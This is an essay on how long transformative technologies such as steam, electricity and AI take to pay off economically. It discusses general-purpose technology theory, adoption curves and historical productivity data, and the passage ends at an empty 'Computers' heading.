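# Technologies that transform civilisation over about a century, and what their pace means for governance and long-run planning

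## What it means for a technology to transform a civilisation over a century

Most inventions improve one product or trade, but a few, such as steam power and electricity, have changed how whole societies work, and each of these two took decades to do it. Economists and historians study such technologies to explain growth. Their history can also help us judge how long a transformation takes and whether laws and institutions can change fast enough to keep up. These questions have some urgency because four technologies now in development might have similar effects: nuclear fusion, quantum computing, synthetic biology and general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do.

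We can't say which technologies transform a civilisation over about a century, or what their pace means for governance and long-run planning, without first defining what counts as a transformation and when it begins and ends. Writers on the subject define these quite differently.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists usually start with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* The paper proposed that whole eras of growth rest on a few key technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor in the past, and semiconductors and computers at the time of writing. It defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

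Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the last criterion "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the core technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. A cheaper, smaller electric motor, for example, makes it worthwhile to invent a washing machine, even if the motor's inventor did not have that use in mind.

*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) tries to measure how well electricity and information technology met these criteria in the United States. Electricity did better on spread. Manufacturing industries adopted it at about the same time, whereas by 1975 computers and software made up more than 5 percent of the capital stock in only the top tenth of sectors, and some sectors made no serious use of them until after 1985. Information technology did better on the other two criteria. Its price fell at least a hundred times faster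 than electricity's had, and patents and trademarks increased more sharply during its rise.

So the two clearest cases of a general-purpose technology excel at different things. Jovanovic and Rousseau also concede that most technologies have all three characteristics to some degree, so the category has no sharp boundary. They mention a stricter test, from the economists Cummins and Violante, under which a technology qualifies once its share of new capital passes a critical level and most industries have adopted it. But someone still has to choose that level, so calling a technology general-purpose remains a judgement of degree, and the label doesn't by itself establish how fast change will happen.

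### Where the clock starts and stops

A new idea goes through several stages before it changes an economy, and people often confuse them. Invention happens when someone shows that a thing can work. The first useful product comes when someone sells or operates a version that does a real job. Diffusion happens as the people, firms and countries that could use the technology adopt it. The economic effect comes when output per hour of work, or another broad measure of prosperity, rises because of the technology.

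Electricity shows how much the choice of stage matters. Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879, and by 1882 a large central power station was running at Pearl Street in New York. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. They interpolated that date from figures for 1890 and 1900, and they do not insist on the one percent threshold. Productivity began to rise only after 1915, and adoption levelled off around 1929.

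How long electricity took to transform civilisation depends on the start and end points chosen. It took 21 years to get from the one-percent mark to the first rise in productivity, and 50 years from Edison's bulb to the plateau. Counting to the plateau from 1831, when Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the generator, gives 98 years. All three figures describe the same history, so a writer can make electricity look fast or slow without saying anything false.

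How long AI has taken to develop also depends on where the count starts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts some sixty years from the field's laboratory foundations to language models that the general public could use. If the count starts with the release of those models, the technology is only a few years old. The claim that AI is spreading faster than electricity did may well be true, but it often compares AI's diffusion with electricity's whole passage from invention to saturation. The comparison means little unless both intervals start and end at equivalent stages.

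### Revolutions, and how far they go

Growth figures also leave out much of what people mean by a transformed civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the wider subject in an essay subtitled "Ethics and policy in the dark". A summary of the essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, defines a technological revolution as a dramatic social change that a new technology brings about relatively quickly, and gives agriculture, movable type, the atomic bomb and the Internet as examples. The word "relatively" lets the definition cover very different speeds. The bomb changed war within a few years, while agriculture, which began some eleven thousand years ago, seems quick only in comparison with the way of life it ended, which was as old as the species.

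Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, mainly considers why it is hard to judge a revolution near its start. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, and it is unclear how far anyone's choices bring it about. It also reshapes culture, and perhaps even human nature, along with material conditions, so the people who live with the result may not share the values of those who made the decisions. The LessWrong entry adds that earlier technologies changed how people deal with the natural world, while future ones might alter memory, mood or mortality directly.

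Bostrom's short précis *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) sets out some of the history. Agriculture made populations explode even as nutrition and quality of life fell, at least at first. Gutenberg's press fed the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and a few hundred years later an improved version of it printed *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom suggests that anyone assessing a new technology today imagine doing the same at the start of one of these earlier revolutions, and ask how good the assessment would have been. He thinks the answer might make assessors more modest about prediction. It might also draw their attention to the further technologies that a first one makes possible, which is close to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's last criterion. According to the précis, the consequences of a technological revolution last for hundreds of years, if not thousands. The period an economist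 assigns to electricity ends in 1929, but electricity plainly continued to have consequences after that.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) offer a scale for ranking technological revolutions. They built it for AI, but they drew it from the history of other technologies and it works for those too. On their account, every transformation involves practically irreversible change: the effects last, undoing them is impossible or extremely costly, and the change creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. "Practically" means that no motivated group could reverse the change, even with all the will, knowledge and resources it could muster. Trying to do without electricity now, for example, would disrupt health care and trade so badly that many people would very likely die.

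A closely related idea is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent. Many people think its layout is poor, but it is very unlikely to change.

Transformations then differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and in extremity (how large the changes are for their time). This gives three levels:

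| Level | What changes | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, typically with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with a radical shift in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

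Unlike the other rows, the bottom row contains no single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that one technology has ever caused change on that scale by itself. Clusters of technologies, together with other social factors, seem to have caused it. Their view is not quite settled, though, because elsewhere in the paper they treat steam power as the advance that at least started the industrial revolution, and they leave open why steam led to so much more change than electricity.

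The industrial revolution in Britain ran from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, and it included factories and railways as well as steam engines. Because that century was the timescale of a whole cluster of technologies, it is not a good reason to expect a single new technology to take a hundred years. AI may be an exception. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that yields many, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. If so, the industrial revolution is a fairer comparison for AI than for fusion.

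Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale treats breadth and extremity as rising together, for what they call pragmatic reasons. This leaves no obvious place for a technology that changes one domain so severely that everything else changes too. A large nuclear war, for example, would have effects far beyond warfare. They partly recognise the problem, and allow that AI surveillance, which they class as narrow, might have much wider effects if it led to robust authoritarian rule.

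Technologies also don't have to move through the levels of transformation in order. Nuclear weapons transformed great-power conflict but didn't lead to broader change, at least not directly. A sudden advance could also bring radical change without smaller changes beforehand to serve as a warning. Governments that wait for such warnings before acting are assuming that change will be gradual.

### Four candidates

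**Fusion** releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. A commercial plant would supply power from an abundant fuel without burning carbon. Fusion probably would not count as a general-purpose technology, though. Every sector could use its electricity, but every sector already has electricity, so fusion would prompt new inventions mainly if it made power much cheaper or available in new places. Nuclear fission is the nearest precedent, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that nuclear power is not broadly considered a general-purpose technology. The Open University's *Technological change and economic growth*, following the historian Joel Mokyr, says that the inventions behind industrial revolutions open up new ways of doing things rather than simply filling gaps in existing ones. By that distinction, fusion at today's electricity prices would only fill a gap.

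**Quantum computing** stores information in quantum states and uses interference between them to solve certain problems far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Its main prospective uses are simulating molecules and materials and breaking some widely used forms of encryption. The machines could improve a lot, and better simulation could lead to inventions in chemistry and medicine. It is doubtful whether quantum computing meets the criterion of spread, since most everyday computing would gain little from it. This assessment could change, because early mainframes also looked like specialised machines.

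**Synthetic biology** is the design and construction of DNA so that cells do something new, such as produce a drug, a material or a food ingredient. It would change how people make things and, in medicine, what they can change about their own bodies. Bostrom's worry about human nature applies most directly to these bodily changes. Synthetic biology does well on improvement and further inventions, but only partly meets the test of spread. Farming, medicine and chemicals could all depend on it, but it has no obvious use in banking.

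**General AI** would change who or what does the work in nearly every occupation. It is an old ambition. Herbert Simon, John Shaw and Allen Newell built a program called the General Problem Solver in 1957, and "general AI" later became a name for all-purpose systems that aim to match human cognition across a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a looser term, "general-purpose AI", for models that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text or operating a computer. A model can fit that description and still fall well short of doing most cognitive work.

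AI also has the best claim of the four to meet all three criteria. *AI and the Economy* (2026) judges that AI already meets them. It supports this with a list of sectors and uses rather than the kind of measurement that Jovanovic and Rousseau attempted, but the list is hard to dispute. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) adds that the agricultural and industrial revolutions began in particular sectors and regions, while AI is spreading through virtually all industries at once over existing digital networks. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone associate their highest level of change with systems that can do most economically relevant tasks, whether as one human-level intelligence or as many separate services, which is very nearly the definition of general AI.

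These four technologies are an energy source, a specialised computer, a method of production and a substitute for labour, so there is no strong reason to expect one timescale to fit them all. However good the underlying science is, a fusion industry has to build power stations, and a new drug from engineered cells has to pass clinical trials. General AI needs data centres and electricity, and firms have to reorganise around it, as factories had to reorganise around the electric motor before electricity made them more productive. Unlike the motor, AI could help with that reorganisation. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes between AI raising productivity, as earlier technologies did, and AI taking part in preparing, carrying out and checking economic activity itself.

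General AI could also take part in research. This is the basis for the thesis of compressed progress, that AI could produce a century of technical progress in roughly a decade. If that is even partly right, the four timescales are not independent. Much of the work needed to bring fusion, quantum computing or synthetic biology into wide use is cognitive, and general AI would shorten the time that work takes. Construction and clinical trials might not speed up nearly as much.

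## Theory: why general-purpose technologies pay off late

In the standard economic model of growth, a better technology raises output as soon as it exists. Electricity took decades to raise output, and computers were also slow to do so. Economists have proposed several reasons for the delay, which could all be true. These reasons matter for forecasting because each depends on circumstances that may not hold for the next technology.

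### Inventors and users wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg studied how the inventors of a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it affect each other. A better motor makes new machines such as the washing machine worth inventing, and those machines make it worth improving the motor. Each side's spending therefore raises the return on the other's, but neither collects all the benefit of its own spending.

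This can stop a worthwhile project. Suppose a motor maker and a machine builder must each spend 10 on a project that would earn them 24 in total, a gain of 4. If the motor maker can charge enough to keep 16, the machine builder would get only 8 for its 10, so it declines. The motor maker then has no machines to put motors in, and doesn't invest either. With an equal split, each would gain 2 if both invested, but whoever invests first loses 10 if the other never follows, so both may still wait.

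Users also fail to coordinate with one another. Early buyers of motors help pay for improvements that later benefit different trades, and they get no reward for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if makers and users deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate too little and too late. Their argument explains the delay but gives no estimate of its length.

### Complementary investment comes before output

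Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, described the delay as a cycle with two phases. A new general-purpose technology does little for the economy until enough compatible inputs exist. In the first phase, developing these inputs takes people away from making goods to sell, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only in the second phase, when there are enough inputs to make the technology worth using. In their follow-up paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of these cycles before sustained growth begins.

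American history fits this loosely. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity growth was lower in both the electricity era and the computer era than in the decades just before. But these are only two cases, and the slump in the early models comes partly from their assumptions. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, point out that these models allow only one general-purpose technology at a time. The models also assume, unrealistically, that everyone recognises the technology on arrival and can foresee its value over its whole life.

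Later models, such as *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, allow any number of general-purpose technologies at once. Bekar and colleagues argue that a new technology can revive growth without causing a slump first. This seems right, since one technology may be paying off while another still absorbs investment. A new technology may well need years of complementary investment, but a national slowdown, or the lack of one, is not a reliable sign of whether a transformation has begun.

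### Firms keep what they know how to use

The inventions of 1860 to 1900 began about 70 years of rapid technical change, but productivity growth took several decades to rise. *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001) explains this delay partly by the fact that much of what firms had learned from decades of running steam-powered factories was useless in electric ones.

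Their revised model, which Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, set out in more detail, makes three assumptions:

- A factory's design fixes its technology, so using a new technology means building a new factory.
- The best available design keeps improving.
- Each factory gets better with practice at using the design it has.

An owner therefore compares an old factory, whose staff have years of practice running it, with a new one that has a better design but staff with no practice in using it. At first the new design is only slightly better, so the old factory is the better choice. Owners whose staff have learned least switch first, and the others follow as the gap in design widens. Meanwhile, the better-run steam factories keep expanding.

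Atkeson and Kehoe started the model in 1869 with output per hour growing at 1.6 percent a year, and then sped up the improvement in new designs enough to raise growth eventually to 3.3 percent. They ran it with different amounts of learning:

| Learning within factories | Years until growth rises by one percentage point | Years until new technologies account for half of output |
|---|---|---|
| As Atkeson and Kehoe estimate it | 50 | 46 |
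| As some earlier studies assume | 8 | 6 |
| None on average | 5 | 4 |

The first row is close to what happened, since electric motors took about 50 years from 1869 to supply half of the mechanical power in American factories. The match is impressive because Atkeson and Kehoe did not tune the model to reproduce that history. But almost all of the delay depends on how much factories learn, and economists disagree about how to measure this. Studies that compare productivity in old and new factories find little learning. Atkeson and Kehoe reply that a factory that improves takes on more workers and machines until its output per worker matches that of other factories, so learning should be measured by how factories grow as they age. This is reasonable, but their growth data come from American factories in 1988, and the model's result depends on factories in the 1870s having learned in much the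 same way.

They also mention, but do not pursue, the simpler possibility that technical change did not really speed up until several decades after 1869, which would leave less of a delay to explain.

If the model is right, electricity is a poor guide to other transitions, because firms build up a lot of know-how about old methods only when methods change slowly. In the model, a new technology takes 72 years to reach half of output in an economy growing at 1.5 percent a year, but only 21 years in one growing at 3.5 percent. For computers to spread as slowly as electricity did, more than half the workforce at the start of the computer era would have had to work in organisations whose business practices were over sixty years old. That would be surprising, although Atkeson and Kehoe had too little data to check it directly.

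Even firms with no know-how to protect can have a good reason to wait if a machine will be better or cheaper in two years. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the rapid fall in computer prices may have slowed adoption for this reason.

### The productivity J-curve

The delays explained so far are real, but Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics can make a delay look worse than it is. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain staff, redesign processes and write software. This work is an investment with lasting value, but national accounts record much of it poorly or not at all. Firms therefore appear to produce less from the same labour and equipment. When the unrecorded investment later raises output, they appear to produce more from the same inputs.

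A hypothetical firm uses 100 units of labour and equipment each year and normally makes 100 units of goods. For two years it diverts a tenth of those inputs to reorganising around new software. From the fourth year, the reorganisation yields 3 extra units of goods a year.

| Year | Measured inputs | Goods produced | Hidden capital built | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
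| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

True productivity counts the hidden capital as output while the firm is building it, and counts its yield of 3 units as an input afterwards. Measured this way, productivity stays constant, because the firm has only made an investment of 20 that earns 15 percent a year. The official figures show a 10 percent fall and then a 14 percent jump. If the technology also made the firm more efficient, true productivity would rise, but the early dip in the official figures could hide the gain.

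The measure at stake is total factor productivity, which is the output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. For one type of capital, the error in its growth rate is:

measured growth − true growth = s × h × (growth of the capital stock − growth of investment)

Here s is measured investment as a share of output, and h is the amount of hidden investment per unit of measured investment. If s is 5 percent, h is 2, investment is growing at 20 percent a year and the capital stock at 8 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 1.2 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 2 percent while the capital stock still grows at 8 percent, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.6 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, even if firms are still making hidden investments.

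Nobody can observe h directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate it from share prices. If investors value firms with a lot of software at far more than their recorded assets, the difference may reflect the training and reorganisation that came with the software. In the published paper, they find that counting hidden investment in computer hardware and software puts American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 version gives a gap of 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Between those dates, the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

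The method relies on the stock market valuing firms correctly. A bubble or monopoly profits would also push share prices above recorded assets. The J-curve is also hard to use in defence of a new technology, because we'd expect weak productivity figures early on whether or not the technology is going to pay off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that the promise of recent technology is unfounded. Whether the extra output arrives should eventually show which view is right.

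### The logistic curve

Adoption often follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve. It follows from assuming that people adopt a technology after meeting others who already have it. New adoption is then fastest when there are many adopters to learn from and many non-adopters left to persuade:

rate of change of share = k × share × (1 − share)

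The constant k sets the speed. Solving the equation gives ln(share / (1 − share)) = k(t − m), where t is the date and m is the date at which half have adopted. Rearranging this gives:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The left-hand side of the solved equation is ln(1/9), or −2.197, at a share of 10 percent and ln(9), or +2.197, at 90 percent. The difference is 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/k years.

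Electricity's share of power in American factories rose from 5 to 50 percent in about 20 years, according to Atkeson and Kehoe. On a logistic curve with growth rate k, that rise takes 2.94/k years, so k is about 0.147 and the rise from 10 to 90 percent should take about 30 years. The fit is decent, since the curve puts electricity's share at 81 percent ten years after the halfway point and the actual figure was a little over 75 percent. A logistic curve never quite reaches zero or 100 percent, so the length of the transition depends on the endpoints chosen. At the same k, going from 1 to 99 percent takes about 62 years, roughly twice as long as going from 10 to 90 percent.

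The formula is of limited use for prediction because early growth on a logistic curve is almost exponential. Early data can therefore fit a technology that will stall at 20 percent of users about as well as one that will reach everybody. The curve also counts only adopters, not how much each of them uses the technology, and cross-country data show that this amount does not follow a logistic path. An S-shaped curve does not prove that adoption spreads by contact, either. Atkeson and Kehoe's model produces one without any contact, because some factories have more know-how to lose than others.

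### Is "general-purpose technology" a useful category?

Some economic historians doubt that the technologies these models describe form a real category. Bekar and colleagues take Alexander Field's 2011 critique as representative. Field pointed out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose and barely matters. He also questioned whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common for us to draw a general lesson from their histories.

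Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply with a stricter definition. They keep the usual three criteria and add that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, develops together with a set of supporting technologies, and usually leads to inventions that change society or politics. The felt-tipped pen does not qualify because other pens can do its job. They accept that some cases will be borderline, but say the same is true of other categories economists find useful, such as monopoly or labour-intensive industry.

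This deals with the pen well enough, but it does less to correct for hindsight. A technology is given the label largely because it spread, so the standard examples are all successes. Bekar and colleagues partly recognise this. They say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, and they cite hydrogen fuel cells as a candidate that had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread. They also argue that failing to find the defining features in a technology doesn't prove it lacks them, which makes it hard to show that any candidate has been wrongly included.

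Hindsight is the more serious problem for forecasting. The models explain why successful technologies took so long to pay off, but we can't use them to predict whether a technology that has not yet paid off will do so. While it is happening, a thirty-year delay looks much the same as a failure.

### What would shorten the delay

If a lack of complements holds a technology back, making them easier to develop or obtain should bring the payoff forward. Better training materials or ready-made software would let firms divert less effort from production. A large customer that commits to buying in advance could help with the coordination problem, because inventors would no longer have to guess whether users will adopt what they invent.

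Existing infrastructure helps for a similar reason. Lasers meet Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's definition, yet they spread through shops, hospitals and observatories without much disruption because they fitted into the existing economy. When Atkeson and Kehoe dropped the assumption that a new technology needs a new factory, the transition became almost immediate. A technology that runs on equipment people already own should therefore spread faster than one that needs new buildings, though firms may still have to reorganise before they benefit much from it.

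When technology has been changing rapidly, firms have less old know-how to protect, but they also have more reason to wait for the next version if they expect the improvement to continue.

New firms have no old methods to give up, so an economy where they can easily enter and grow should change faster than one that relies on established firms to refit. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that new firms invested more relative to established ones during both the electricity and computer eras, although this doesn't show that they sped up either transition. New firms also take time to have much effect. In the American data Atkeson and Kehoe used, new factories tended to start small and often failed, and the survivors kept growing for as long as 20 years.

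## Economic history: steam, electricity and computers

Economic historians have measured how long steam took to produce economic gains in Britain, and how long electricity and computers took in the United States. Most of these measurements use growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources.

### How growth accounting works

Output can grow because people work more, because they have more equipment and buildings, or because they get more out of both. Growth accounting measures the contributions of extra labour and extra capital, and attributes whatever growth remains to total factor productivity:

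growth of total factor productivity = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

British output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) weights capital growth at 0.4 and labour growth at 0.6. Capital grew by 2.25 percent a year, which accounts for 0.90 percentage points of output growth, and labour grew by 1.25 percent, which accounts for 0.75 points. The remaining 0.75 points are growth in total factor productivity.

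The same method can isolate a single technology. A technology raises output per worker when each worker has more of the new machines, and also when the machines do the same job at a lower cost. Crafts estimated both effects for stationary steam engines, which drove pumps and mills rather than trains and ships. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and income from the engines was about 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth in output per worker a year. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices over the same period. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved the equivalent of 1.84 percent of national output, or about 0.05 points a year. Together, the two effects contributed 0.14 points a year.

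This measures how much growth came through steam engines, but not how much slower growth would have been without them. Investors would presumably have put their money into something else, which is why the economic historian Robert Fogel counted only the cost savings. The method also misses spillovers, the benefits a technology brings to people who don't pay for them.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, when Britain was already using an older design by Thomas Newcomen. Crafts gives these figures for British horsepower:

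| Year | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, and steam engines then made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Water power kept growing for decades because it was still good value for many jobs. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services used hardly any.

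The main problem with early steam engines was how much coal they burned. Newcomen's engines needed about 30 pounds to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's needed 12.5. Both worked at low pressure. Higher pressure gets more work from the same coal, but it requires much better boilers. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

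Engineers in Cornwall were building high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because the tin mines there paid a lot for coal. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so high-pressure engines were not worth the extra expense there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. A typical mill paid about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Anyone judging steam power in 1830 would have seen a sixty-year-old technology whose price had not fallen for thirty years, even though its most productive period was about to begin.

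Coal was an even bigger problem at sea, where it took up space that could have held cargo. A ship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but in 1870 steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and light steel hulls had made it profitable to steam from Britain to the Far East.

Crafts estimated how many percentage points each use of steam added to the annual growth of British output per worker:

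| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's total contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Counting only the cost savings, as Fogel did, roughly halves the figure for those years, to 0.21 points, but does not change when the peak occurred.

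Railways brought economic benefits much sooner. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of a year's national output. But railways drew on sixty years of earlier work on engines. Their benefits took a few decades to arrive if we treat railways as a separate technology, but nearly a century if we treat them as a use of steam.

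These estimates also make it hard to argue that steam power started the industrial revolution, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest in places. Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830, and inventors originally designed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Even at its peak, steam accounted for only perhaps a third of the growth in British output per worker. Crafts concedes that spillovers may have been substantial after 1850, when better engines allowed larger factories and cheaper shipping allowed countries to specialise. Including them would probably raise the estimate of steam's contribution, but mostly after 1850, so the delay would look just as long.

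### Electricity: from one shaft to many motors

American factories began using electric motors in the early 1880s. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899. Their share rose to 25 percent in 1909, just over 53 percent in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the whole factory.

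At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. During the 1890s some factories changed to "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The last stage was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

Many owners bought motors to save coal, but this could never have cut their costs much. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25 percent, and fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs.

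Redesigning the factory mattered much more. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, move heavy parts by crane and let in more light. They could also extend the building without rebuilding the power system. In 1901 F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so they may well overstate the typical gain.

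If engineers knew about these benefits in 1901, it may seem odd that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. Devine describes several obstacles:

- **Motors:** Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load.
- **Machine tools:** Manufacturers had designed their tools for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product lines for unit drive.
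- **Power supply:** In 1909, 64 percent of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity that they generated themselves. By 1919 utilities with large, efficient turbines supplied 57 percent of it.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give most weight to a different obstacle. It did not pay to replace a factory that still worked, even if its layout suited steam. Many owners therefore added motors to old buildings and did not build new ones until the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

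### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which David and Wright take as a sign of a common cause. Electricity is the obvious candidate, because output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. According to Devine, output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

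But labour also became much more expensive at about this time. More than a million Europeans a year were moving to the United States until the First World War, and then new laws, stopped most of them. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that the new factories and the new labour market together caused the surge in productivity.

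Electrification seems to have raised productivity in more than one country, but by very different amounts. In Britain, productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2 percent a year to 4.3 percent in the 1920s and then fell back, although an older set of Japanese estimates shows no such surge. David and Wright attribute part of Britain's smaller gain to schools and training that produced too few of the adaptable workers the new factories needed.

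### How well a simple curve fits

The table compares the logistic curve for electricity more closely with the record, using Devine's figures. The curve has a growth rate, k, of about 0.147 and a halfway point set at 1919. The table also includes the curve a forecaster could have drawn in 1909 using only the figures for 1899 and 1909.

| Year | Devine's record | Curve through 1899 and 1919 (k = 0.147) | Curve through 1899 and 1909 (k = 0.185) |
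|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% | 68% |
| 1929 | 78% | 81% | 93% |

The first curve is 3 points too high in 1929 and 6 points too low in 1909. Using the more exact figure of 53 percent for 1919 makes the prediction for 1929 slightly worse, at 84 percent.

The forecaster in 1909 would have done much worse, expecting electricity to supply about two-thirds of factory power by 1919, a share it did not reach until about 1924. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but the rate fell from about 0.185 in the first decade to about 0.12 in the next two. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the early data. If the true share in 1899 was 4 percent rather than 5, the prediction for 1919 rises from 68 to 73 percent, even further from the actual share.

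### Evidence from individual factories

National figures can't show whether electricity made factories more productive or whether factories that were already more productive adopted it. Damron (2025) addressed this in *Gains from factory electrification* using reports from individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. The main data cover 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent by 1926.

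Damron compared how much each mill's productivity changed when it electrified with the change over the same years in mills that did not electrify. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify, which makes it less likely that better mills adopted first.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11 percent more productive than those without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water were only 1 to 3 percent more productive, a difference that could be due to chance. This supports the view that the gains came from redesign, though for this result Damron compared different mills rather than following the same ones over time. Electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men and women by a few percent but had no clear effect on the lowest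 wages.

A gain of 9 percent is also small compared with growth in the 1920s, which at 5.3 percent a year came to about 68 percent over the decade. More than half of factory power was already electric when that decade began. Cotton may not be typical, since the factories that Damron could trace in other industries raised output per worker by about 25 percent. The reports also don't show when a factory that already had electricity moved from group drive to unit drive. Still, earlier studies that Damron cites attribute only a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929 to electricity. It seems likely that at least half of the growth in the decade usually cited as showing electricity's benefits had other causes.

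Damron also found some reasons for the delay. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were larger mills and firms with more capital. Mills that relied on water power, which was cheap to run, switched less readily than steam-powered mills. New mills had no old equipment to replace, and most that opened after 1915 used electricity from the start.

### Computers

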